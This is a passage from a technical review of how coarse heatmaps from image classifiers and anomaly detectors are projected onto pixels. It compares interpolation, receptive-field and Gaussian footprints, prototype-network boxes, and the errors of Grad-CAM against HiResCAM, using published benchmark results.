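The number of cells that can respond to a small defect explains much of this. With a 62-pixel field and a stride of 8, a defect of a few pixels in the middle of the image lies in the fields of about 60 of the 784 cells. With a 243-pixel field, the defect lies in the fields of all 784. Since the loss depends only on the average score, the network with the larger field can signal the defect with cells anywhere on the grid.

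No projection can correct a heatmap whose high scores are already in the wrong cells, and a wider Gaussian would only spread those scores further. Changing the receptive field means changing the network, which may also learn different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of field size. Still, the drop of 0.13 is twice the gain from choosing a better Gaussian.

*[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2022), an independent replication, supports the main FCDD results. It reran the original code on MVTec-AD and two other datasets, and the AUC for each class differed from the published value by at most 2%, and by less than 1% on average. The report advises caution about the claim that FCDD outperforms the best earlier methods, but this caution does not affect the comparison between widths.

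Engineers have since applied the same projection to photographs of damaged structures. Yasuno, Okano and Fujii (2023), in *One-class Damage Detector Using Deeper Fully Convolutional Data Descriptions for Civil Application*, trained FCDD to find cracks in pavements, exposed steel in bridges and damage to dams. The AUC for sorting whole images into damaged and undamaged ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. These figures do not measure the projection's accuracy, because the detector scores each image by adding up the coarse grid's scores before enlarging the grid.

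The colour scale can also make the Gaussian look wider. Yasuno and colleagues end the scale at a quarter of the maximum to make the damage stand out, so every pixel above that level gets the strongest colour. With a standard deviation of 12 pixels, one active cell would appear as a uniform disc 40 pixels across, although the score falls by three quarters from centre to edge.

### Smoothing in recent detectors

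Later anomaly detectors often smooth their maps by a fixed amount, which does not require measuring the receptive field. *Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, applies a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 pixels to the finished map.

*Flow Mismatching* (Chen, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such smoothing. Its detector uses a generative model trained to turn random noise into images of normal products. At several points on the way from noise to a test image, the detector compares the direction the model predicts with the direction that leads to the test image. The squared difference at each pixel, averaged over these points, is the pixel's anomaly score. Because the heatmap starts out as scores on pixels rather than on the cells of a classifier's last layer, the smoothing has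 no receptive field to reproduce.

Chen and colleagues applied 57 smoothing settings to the same heatmaps, using MVTec-AD and VisA, another collection of product photographs. Besides pixel AUC, they report average precision (AP), which depends on how many of the highest-scoring pixels are defective. The table gives the results in percent for a smoothing window 11 pixels wide.

| Standard deviation | MVTec-AD, pixel AUC | MVTec-AD, AP | VisA, pixel AUC | VisA, AP |
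|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 88.0 | 39.5 | 91.4 | 27.3 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 61.4 | 96.2 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 67.6 | 97.3 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 67.9 | 97.7 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 97.7 | 67.5 | 97.8 | 38.3 |
| 6 | 97.7 | 66.6 | 97.8 | 37.0 |

In *Flow Mismatching*, smoothing raises the pixel AUC on MVTec-AD by almost 10 points, more than FCDD gained from a wider Gaussian. Smoothing can therefore produce a large gain without being matched to a receptive field, which weakens the FCDD sweep as evidence for matching widths. The comparison is imperfect because the unsmoothed maps in *Flow Mismatching* contain random noise from sampling, and blurring removes much of it.

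The best width also depends on the measure. On VisA, AP peaks at a standard deviation of 2 and then falls by almost 5 points, while pixel AUC continues to rise. This happens because defects usually occupy a small part of the image. Suppose 500 of the 50,176 pixels in an image are defective, 500 normal pixels around the defect score higher than all of them, and the other normal pixels score lower. The pixel AUC is still 0.99, because the 500 false alarms are only 1% of the normal pixels, but AP is about 0.31. Pixel AUC hardly penalises a patch that spills over the edge of a defect, so Liznerski and colleagues might have found a narrower optimum with AP.

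The widest settings in the table differ little in practice because the 11-pixel window cuts off the Gaussian's tails. Raising the nominal standard deviation from 4 to 6 increases the actual one only from 2.8 to 3.0 pixels. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about Gaussians as wide as those in FCDD or Extended-CAM.

Medical images raise the same problem with small targets. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), a method for finding brain lesions in newborns, replaces each score with the average over a 5×5 neighbourhood. According to the paper, a larger window can dilute small lesions and spread high scores into nearby healthy tissue. The window size came from tests on a validation set, so it reflects the lesions and the noise in the maps rather than a network's receptive field.

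*FATE* (2026), a detector for industrial defects, goes further and subtracts the broad part of the map. It works on a 56×56 grid, smooths with a standard deviation of 0.8 cells and then subtracts a fraction of a copy blurred with a standard deviation of 2 cells. This suppresses gradual changes from uneven lighting. One branch first subtracts a broader blur, with a standard deviation of 4 cells, to preserve the narrow peaks from scratches and small holes. Extended-CAM would spread those peaks over a large part of the image if the network's effective receptive field were wide.

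## Prototype networks: interpolation and receptive fields compared directly

Prototype networks, which compare image parts with learned examples, are a cleaner test of projections than Grad-CAM because the classifier uses the scores in their coarse heatmaps. The heatmap shows exactly which cell contributed to the class score, so the projection is the most likely cause when a highlighted region is wrong.

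### How ProtoPNet finds and boxes a part

ProtoPNet made this kind of network popular. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained it to recognise 200 bird species and 196 car models. An ordinary convolutional network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, first turns each 224×224 bird photograph into a 7×7 grid. A prototype is a list of numbers with one entry per channel, so ProtoPNet can compare it directly with the activations of any cell. Each species has ten prototypes, and the network processes each of them as follows:

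1. Compute the squared distance $d^2$ between the prototype and each of the 49 cells.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite.
3. Keep only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. Multiply it by a weight for each class and add the results to the class scores.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the activations of the nearest cell from the training images of the same species, so every prototype comes from a specific cell in a real photograph. In one example, a woodpecker's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.013.

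To show the match, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7×7 similarity grid with bicubic interpolation and draws the smallest box that contains the top 5% of pixels. It does the same for the training image that supplied the prototype. The user sees the two boxes side by side and reads them as "this part looks like that part".

The similarity scores are part of the classification, but the boxes are not, although Chen and colleagues stress that these explanations are not reconstructed afterwards. Only the best cell affects the class score, while the enlarged map also contains the other 48. If a cell in the top-left corner and one in the bottom-right corner have almost the same similarity, the box must enclose both peaks and covers about three quarters of the image. ProtoTree, a related network that ends in a decision tree, avoids this by setting all cells except the best one to zero before enlarging the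 grid.

### The receptive-field objection and PixPNet

Carmichael and colleagues object that even a compact box is more precise than the architecture supports, because most of these networks have a mean receptive field of 100% of the input image.

Carmichael and colleagues give about 70%, for VGG-19, as the lowest value among the networks tested in earlier work. But Chen and colleagues also tested VGG-16, for which Carmichael and colleagues calculate 52.5%. The objection still applies, because a box around 5% of the pixels is only about a tenth as large as 52.5%. This could have been checked from the start, because ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it, according to Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

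PixPNet, the alternative that Carmichael and colleagues propose, changes both the network and the projection. It takes its cells from a shallower network or an earlier layer, so that each cell's field covers a part of the object instead of the whole image. An algorithm called FunctionalRF then finds the exact field of every cell:

1. Sort the network's operations so that each one comes after all the operations that feed it.
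2. Record that each position in the input image depends only on itself.
3. For every cell of each later layer, look up which earlier cells its operation reads, and collect the pixels on which those cells depend.
4. Merge the resulting blocks of pixels wherever they form a larger block, which saves time and memory.

For example, a 5×5 kernel centred on row 3, column 3 of the image yields a block spanning rows 1–5 and columns 1–5. Blocks that do not fit together stay separate.

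The region shown for a match is the receptive field of the best-matching cell. For a full heatmap, PixPNet assigns each cell's value to its whole receptive field and takes the maximum where fields overlap.

The wide Gaussian that PixPNet applies inside each field matters for the tests that follow. Without it, all pixels in a field would have the same score, and their ranking would be arbitrary.

### The relevance ordering test

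Carmichael and colleagues compared the two projections with the relevance ordering test. It measures how quickly a prototype's similarity recovers when pixels return to the image in the order of their heatmap scores:

1. Compute the heatmap for one image and one prototype of its class.
2. Start from an image of random pixels.
3. Restore the original pixels one at a time, beginning with the highest-scoring ones, and record the prototype's similarity after each step.
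4. Repeat this for all prototypes of the class and for 50 random samples, and average the results.

The table summarizes the recovery in two ways. "Pixels needed" is the share of the image that the test had to restore before the similarity returned to its original value, so lower is better. "Area" is the area under the recovery curve, where 0 corresponds to the random image and 1 to the original similarity, so higher is better. A "stage" is a group of blocks in a ResNet.

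| Network and layer | Mean receptive field | Pixels needed, interpolation | Pixels needed, receptive fields | Area, interpolation | Area, receptive fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 9.7% | 84.1% | 13.0% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 15.7% | 35.5% | 7.0% | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5% | 55.5% | 32.0% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4% | 92.9% | 43.4% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
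| ResNet-18, second stage | 15.4% | 96.8% | 4.1% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Wide-ResNet-50, third stage | 69.9% | 39.6% | 13.0% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, third stage | 69.8% | 97.8% | 72.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The receptive-field projection did better on both measures in all ten networks tested, including three that the table leaves out. But the test favours it by construction. The best cell depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, so restoring the whole field is certain to restore the cell's similarity. The receptive-field map ranks those pixels near the top, whereas interpolation ranks each pixel by the cells nearest to it. A pixel near the edge of the field may lie beneath a cell with low similarity, in which case the test restores it very late under interpolation.

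Carmichael and colleagues state that a faithful map should need no more pixels than the receptive field contains. In three of the ten networks, their own map needs more pixels than the mean receptive field contains. For VGG-13 after the fourth pooling layer, it needs 13.0% of the image, although even a central cell's field covers only 11.5%. A likely cause is that the test restores pixels from the fields of other cells with similar scores before it has restored all of the best cell's field.

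The gap also looks much larger in pixels needed than in area. For ResNet-18, the interpolated map needs 96.8% of the pixels, but its area is 0.88. Most of the similarity must therefore return long before that point, and the rest depends on a few pixels that the map ranks low.

The receptive-field map often succeeds with far less than a whole field. In ResNet-18, it needs 4.1% of the pixels, about a quarter of the mean field, and in Wide-ResNet-50 it needs less than a fifth of the mean field. The pixels near the centre were apparently enough, which supports ranking pixels from the centre outwards and is evidence against treating all parts of the field as equally important.

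The test also does not establish how wide a footprint should be. If only one cell has a high score, a narrow Gaussian and a wide one centred on the same point rank the pixels in the same order. A stronger test would include a map that ranks pixels by their distance from the best cell, without using the receptive field. If that map did as well as PixPNet's, the advantage would come from concentrating on the best cell.

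### Finding the same part in different images

Carmichael and colleagues also measured consistency, the percentage of prototypes that fall on the same annotated body part, such as a beak or a wing, in at least 80% of the images. To make the results comparable with earlier work, they used a 72×72-pixel window, about 10% of the image, for both projections. Consistency therefore depends on where a projection places the window, and the size of the receptive field has no direct effect.

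For VGG-16 after the fifth pooling layer, consistency was 69.5% with receptive fields and 44.1% with interpolation. For ResNet-18, the figures were 59.2% and 25.2%. But both projections scored 56.4% for Wide-ResNet-50, and interpolation scored higher for ResNet-50, at 53.5% against 47.9%. Carmichael and colleagues claim that their projection is better on every network, which is therefore incorrect for consistency.

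The tie may also be unreliable, because the consistency and stability scores for Wide-ResNet-50 are identical to those for another network, ResNeXt, which suggests a copying error. Stability is the percentage of cases in which the window still covers the same body parts after noise is added to the image. Receptive fields scored higher on stability in all ten networks, for example 64.2% against 46.0% for VGG-19 after the fifth pooling layer.

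Large fields may explain the ResNet-50 result. At the third stage, each field is 267 pixels wide, and the field of the top-left cell is centred on pixel 0. Only pixels 0 to 133 of that field lie on the image, so the middle of the visible part is at about pixel 67. A 72-pixel window centred there starts near pixel 31 and misses the cell's own centre. Along each axis, the middles of the visible parts of all the fields lie between about pixels 67 and 149. Centring the windows on these points would pull the windows towards the middle of the image, while interpolation keeps the peaks close to the cells.

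### What a smaller field costs

Restricting the receptive field reduced accuracy. The table shows PixPNet's accuracy on uncropped photographs.

| Network and layer | Mean receptive field | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 15.7% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling | 33.5% | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5% | 79.8% | 84.9% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4% | 80.1% | 86.4% |

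Accuracy falls by 3.7 points for birds and 6.4 points for cars between the largest and the smallest receptive field in the table. Some of the loss may come from using fewer layers, because the experiment changes depth and field size together.

PixPNet's most accurate version for birds, built on ResNeXt, reaches 81.8%, but its mean receptive field is 100% of the image. By the criterion Carmichael and colleagues apply to other networks, it localises to the entire image, yet they count it among the networks that localise to object parts.

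Comparisons with rival networks are difficult because many of them use photographs cropped around the bird. Among the compared networks that use cropping and keep real image patches as prototypes, the best published accuracy was 86.1%. Carmichael and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's code used accuracy on the test images to decide when to stop training, and that its successors' code had no separate validation set either. Some of the published accuracies may therefore be too high.

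### How much pixels outside the box matter

Effective receptive fields are often much smaller than theoretical ones, so a small box could be roughly right even in a network with a mean receptive field of 100%.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this by changing only the pixels outside the box. They used four prototype networks built on ResNet-34, whose cells all have fields that cover the whole image. The networks were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet, which measures similarity differently, and ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes. For each test photograph of a bird, the benchmark works as follows:

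1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity.
2. Enlarge its similarity grid with bilinear interpolation, and draw a box around the top 10% of the pixels.
3. Compute how a small change to each pixel outside the box would affect the similarity, and adjust those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat the adjustment 40 times, leaving the inside of the box unchanged.
5. Compare the similarity, the position of the box and the predicted species with those for the original image.

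In the table, "shift of the box" is the percentage of the old and new boxes' combined area that only one of them covers. The last row is for a version of ProtoPNet that Sacha and colleagues trained to ignore the area outside the box.

| Network | Drop in similarity | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
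| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Pixels outside the box affect both similarity scores and classification. In ProtoPNet, the changes reduced the similarity by almost a quarter, and an average of 13.5 additional prototypes of other species then scored higher than the original one. ProtoTree misclassified another 12% of the images, even though its best prototype lost only 6.5% of its similarity.

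The benchmark searches for the most damaging changes, so its results do not describe the typical influence of the surroundings. A natural change of background might have much less effect. The results also do not establish the true worst case, because the search has limited steps and may miss changes that would reduce the similarity further.

The percentages are also hard to compare across networks. ProtoPNet's similarity formula is very sensitive near a perfect match. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match scores 9.2, and a squared distance of only 0.01 halves that score. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet resists the changes mainly because its similarity formula is different. When they removed two special terms from TesNet's training objective, the results stayed about the same.

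How far the box moves depends partly on the percentile rule. For two square boxes of typical size, ProtoPNet's average of 24% corresponds to a sideways shift of about 10 pixels. But the box can move even if the best cell stays the same, because changes elsewhere in the image alter the other cells and therefore the top 10% of pixels. In one retrained version of TesNet, the similarity dropped by only 0.1%, but the boxes differed by 9%.

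The retrained ProtoPNet is the strongest evidence that the receptive field should not be equated with the region the network uses. Sacha and colleagues ran each training image through the network twice, once unchanged and once with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalised differences between the two similarity grids. They also covered random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. Retraining reduced the drop in similarity from 23.7% to 1.7%, although the architecture and theoretical receptive field were unchanged. Training can thus make a network depend mostly on the region in the box.

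The double pass through the network increased training time by about 40%. Covering random rectangles alone took less time and reduced the drop to 5.0%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 76.4% to 78.6%. ProtoPNet's explanations could therefore be made more local without making the network less accurate.

Receptive field size may still have some effect. With VGG-16 in place of ResNet-34, ProtoPNet's similarity dropped by 7.0% instead of 23.7%. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's narrower receptive field, but the two networks also differ in depth and use of skip connections.

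### Interpolation compared with tracing the similarity back

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared interpolation with two methods that calculate which pixels of a particular image account for the best cell's similarity.

- **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes the gradient of the similarity with respect to each pixel and averages the gradients over the copies. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies and multiplied the result by the pixel values.
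- **Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP)** starts with the similarity score and divides it among the activations of the cell. It then passes these shares back through the network, layer by layer, until they reach the pixels. PRP is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which aims to keep the total constant on the way, and adds a special rule for the step that computes the similarity.

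Both methods can produce isolated bright pixels, so Xu-Darme and colleagues smoothed the maps with a small Gaussian. They then deleted up to 2% of the image, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and measured how much of the similarity remained in the same cell. The table shows the average share remaining across deletions from 0 to 2%. A lower figure means the map's highest-scoring pixels mattered more to the similarity.

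| Network and images | Interpolation | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with VGG-19, cropped birds | 74.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree with ResNet-50, birds | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree with ResNet-50, cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

Interpolation did worst in every row. For ProtoTree on birds, deleting the pixels that interpolation ranked highest made almost no difference. The gap was smaller on cropped photographs, where the bird fills more of the image and even a poorly placed region is likely to cover something important.

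The test favors SmoothGrad because it ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the score the test measures. Deleting many small details can also disturb a network more than deleting one patch of the same total area. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited the deletions to 2% to avoid very unnatural images, but this only reduces the problem.

Deleting up to 10% of the image reduced the similarity between prototypes and their own training images to less than a fifth of its original value. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the pixels was enough, although nearly every cell's receptive field covers almost the whole image. ProtoTree and ProtoPNet with VGG-19 required about 7%. These results support the view that influence is concentrated in a small share of the pixels. They do not prove that the remaining pixels have no effect, because removing a few details may be enough to ruin a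 match that also depends on the surroundings.

Imprecise boxes can make a network look biased when it is not. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often less than 5% of the highlighted region overlapped with the bird. For ProtoTree on test images, this happened for 51.9% of regions when they were produced with interpolation, 14.5% with SmoothGrad and 0.5% with PRP. A user who saw the interpolated regions might conclude that the network was comparing only tree branches, when it was also using the bird.

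A network can rely on the background, so overlap with the bird does not prove that a map is accurate. Here, the deletion results make the PRP maps more credible. The opposite error also occurs in earlier work on PRP cited by Xu-Darme and colleagues, where ProtoPNet's usual boxes hid the network's reliance on an irrelevant artefact, such as a watermark.

Carmichael and colleagues included PRP in their relevance ordering test and got less favourable results. For ResNet-18, PRP needed 25.4% of the pixels to restore the similarity, compared with 4.1% for receptive fields and 96.8% for interpolation. For ResNet-50, it needed all the pixels and had an area of 0.34, worse than interpolation's 0.42.

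The difference between the tests could explain the disagreement. Suppose a match requires both an eye and the outline of the head. A map that highlights only the eye does well when the test deletes pixels, because the match fails without the eye. The same map does badly when the test adds pixels to random noise, because the match also needs the outline. PRP may be good at finding a few critical details and poor at ranking everything else. The two papers also used different networks, and neither used deletion to compare PRP with receptive fields.

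### Choices in later evaluations

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, chose PRP to display the prototypes of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet, a newer network that learns its prototypes indirectly. They cite Xu-Darme and colleagues, who criticized interpolation and proposed other methods for locating the relevant pixels. PRP also lets them display prototypes the same way for networks that compute their similarity grids differently.

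The choice of projection affects many designs beyond these three. Li and colleagues list 14 prototype models, at least nine of which compare prototypes with individual patches of a feature map. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet all inherited ProtoPNet's code, including its use of interpolated boxes.

Replacing interpolation takes extra work for each architecture. Carmichael and colleagues could apply the available PRP software only to ResNets. Schlinge and colleagues left out transformer-based prototype networks, partly because no suitable visualisation software was available.

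## Errors that arise before the map is enlarged

Grad-CAM can give a high score to a cell that the classifier ignored, because it weights the channels by gradients averaged over all cells. The overlay then colours the wrong region even if the projection is perfect. In a prototype network, by contrast, the similarity grid shows exactly which cell counted towards the class score.

### Averaged gradients and ignored cells

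Draelos and Carin trace the problem to this averaging. Because each channel has one weight for the whole grid, its contribution to the map has the same pattern as its activations, with the signs reversed if the weight is negative. If the later layers use the channel in one part of the grid and ignore it in another, the map cannot show the difference.

A 2×2 grid with one channel is enough to prove this. Suppose the network ends in a single fully connected layer whose weight for the bottom-right cell is zero. The gradients then equal the weights.

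| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The gradients average 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the activations and ranks the bottom-right cell highest. But that cell's activation has no effect on the class score, which is 6 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 9 without the bias.

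With several channels, Grad-CAM's score for a cell (before the ReLU) exceeds the cell-by-cell score by

$$\sum_k\Big(\alpha^c_k-\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}.$$

In an ignored cell all the gradients are zero, so Grad-CAM's entire score for it is error.

Draelos and Carin's guarantee for the cell-by-cell formula, HiResCAM, applies only at the last convolutional layer of networks with a single fully connected layer. A weaker property holds for every network. If the later layers ignore a cell, its gradients are zero and so is its HiResCAM score. But a score of zero does not prove that the classifier ignored the cell. Suppose a later layer computes max(0, 1 − a) from an activation a of 3. The gradient is zero, but replacing the 3 with 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

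### How often the two maps differ

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, since the two methods' maps would otherwise be identical. For the ResNet, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but only because its own map was the reference. The two methods therefore disagree on real photographs, and the size of the disagreement varies by class.

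Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps and collected five answers to each question. For 16 of the 20 classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight larger more often than the HiResCAM one. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM in 71% of answers and HiResCAM in 14%. Potted plants were the clearest exception, with 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM. In one photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the image.

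On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM placed the evidence for two lung abnormalities in the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM placed it in the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject the classifier for an error it had not made.

The same flaw affects segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, note that a Grad-CAM map for one small region gives equal weight to distant positions that are unlikely to have influenced that region. Their alternative takes the average or maximum of the gradients within small windows. It is equivalent to HiResCAM when each window is one cell, and to Grad-CAM when it averages over the whole grid.

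### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested several methods on a network for which part of the correct answer is known in advance. They removed VGG-16's last pooling layer, which leaves a 14×14 grid, and permanently set to zero all weights connecting the lower nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. As a result, only the top five rows can affect the class score.

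The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, lie outside the receptive fields of all the cells in those five rows. The network classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the mask, so it is still a realistic classifier. It probably stays this accurate because most ImageNet photographs show the object near the middle.

The paper also contains a theorem about a simpler network before training. The network has one convolutional layer with $V$ kernels, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, and all other weights are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\tau$. For more than 20 kernels, the expected Grad-CAM score of a cell satisfies

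$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h\times w$ is the size of the grid before pooling, $h'\times w'$ is its size afterwards, and $m$ is the patch of the image beneath the cell. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network does not use.

The proof has three steps:

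1. Each channel weight is an average of random numbers, so it follows a Gaussian with a mean of zero. For fixed activations, the cell's score before the ReLU is a sum of such weights times the activations, so it also has a mean of zero.
2. The ReLU removes the negative half of this distribution, which leaves a positive average proportional to the spread.
3. The spread grows with the cell's activations, and Chebyshev's inequality (a general limit on how often a random quantity falls far from its mean) shows that the activations are rarely all small. The 20 in the bound comes from this step.

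The derivation is the same for cells in the used and ignored halves, so before training, Grad-CAM's scores do not distinguish the two halves on average. The expected score is positive because the ReLU sets negative scores to zero. For a given image and set of kernels, an active cell in the ignored half gets a positive score in only half of the random networks. The theorem does not cover trained networks, which is why the experiment with VGG-16 matters.

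### How much importance lands on the unseen part

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built two datasets of 100 images. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. Each STACK-MIX image joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. STACK-GEN consists of pictures from an image generator, cropped so that one animal lies mostly in the unseen part.

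They enlarged each map to 224×224 pixels and divided the L2 norm of the unseen part (the square root of the sum of its squared scores) by the norm of the whole map. The table gives the average ratios, multiplied by 100.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
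| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each figure is 100 times the square root of the share of a map's squared score that lies in the unseen part, not a percentage of the total score. A map with Grad-CAM's value of 22.7 therefore has about 5% of its squared score there. A uniform map, which carries no information, would have 24% there and get 49, and only Eigen-CAM did worse than that.

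Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Score-CAM finds a channel's weight by masking the image with the channel's activations, and Ablation-CAM finds it by switching the channel off. Both still apply one weight to the whole channel, so measuring the weight differently does not remove the error.

Grad-CAM had also passed an earlier check by Adebayo and colleagues, which tests whether a heatmap changes when the network's weights are randomised. A heatmap can therefore depend on the network's weights and still highlight a region that cannot affect the network's output.

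### Separating the weights from the projection

We can tell from the masked network's geometry how much of these figures could come from the projection. With pixel rows counted from 0, the lowest row of cells used is centred at row 71.5. Its bilinear interpolation weights reach down to row 87, and its theoretical receptive field reaches down to row 169.

| Pixel rows | Share of the image | Can affect the class score | Coloured by the used cells |
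|---|---|---|---|
| 0–87 | 39% | Yes | Yes |
| 88–169 | 37% | Yes | No |
| 170–223 | 24% | No | No |

Interpolation cannot have spread any of the measured importance from the used cells into the unseen part, because those cells' tent-shaped interpolation weights end 82 rows above it. Spreading each cell's value over its whole receptive field would not reach the unseen part either. Even a Gaussian of the width that Kim and colleagues measured for VGG-16 would put only about 0.2% of the lowest used row's weight there.

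The colour in the unseen part comes from the bottom four rows of cells, which the classifier does not use. Their receptive fields extend into the visible part, so an animal there may have activated them. But these activations do not affect the class score, so the cells should score zero. All of the measured share therefore comes from the weights. HiResCAM scored zero with the same network and images, which confirms this.

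HiResCAM's map has a different error: its cell scores correctly leave out the ignored rows, but the bilinear footprint is too small. The map leaves rows 88–169 blank, although those pixels can affect the class score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the blank area therefore covers 61% of the image instead of the 24% that cannot affect the score. If the measured Gaussian also applies to this network, about 31% of the lowest used row's average influence comes from rows 88–169.

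### Disconnected tiles and the choice of layer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built similar tests from four photographs arranged in a 2×2 grid of 448×448 pixels. The score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the correct tile, so a uniform map gets 0.25. They used three versions:

- **GridPG** passes the whole grid through an ordinary classifier. Any tile can affect any class, so colour on a second tile may be correct, for example if both tiles show dogs.
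- **DiFull** processes each tile separately and gives it its own class output. The other tiles cannot affect that output.
- **DiPart** also gives each tile its own output, but processes the grid as one image, so receptive fields can cross the borders.

In DiFull and DiPart, the top-left and bottom-right tiles show the same class. Only one of them could affect the output in DiFull, but Grad-CAM coloured both because it uses averaged gradients, which are the same for both positions. Layer-CAM does not average the gradients and avoided this error.

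Gradient-based methods without averaging scored nearly perfectly in DiFull. One of them multiplies each value by its gradient, which on the last feature map is the cell-by-cell formula. Rao and colleagues attribute the small drops in score at later layers to bilinear enlargement.

If every cell in the correct tile has the same score and all others score zero, interpolation moves an estimated 1.8% of the total score into neighbouring tiles for VGG-19's last convolutional layer, and 3.5% for ResNet-152's coarser grid. The loss is largest, at 23%, when the only active cell is in the corner where the four tiles meet. Interpolation therefore moves scores only a short distance across a tile's border and can't highlight a distant tile.

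Overlapping receptive fields also had little effect. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), the earlier version of the study, reports that in DiPart, gradient-based maps at the input pixels spread only into a narrow strip around the correct tile of a VGG-11 grid.

Rao and colleagues then applied every method at several depths. In GridPG, Grad-CAM localised poorly except near the last layer. Multiplying values by their gradients gave noisy maps at the input but localised about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over such methods came from comparing its last-layer maps with their input-level maps.

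Computing a map is also easier at the last layer, because all the convolutions are left to the projection. At an earlier layer, the projection has to account for fewer convolutions, but the scores on the grid become less reliable.

These tests cannot detect errors within a tile. A map that highlighted the wrong half of the correct photograph would get a perfect score, so Rao and colleagues treat success in DiFull as necessary but not sufficient.

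### Scores based on object outlines

Many studies compare heatmaps with boxes or outlines people have drawn around objects. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the highlighted and annotated regions divided by the total area they cover.

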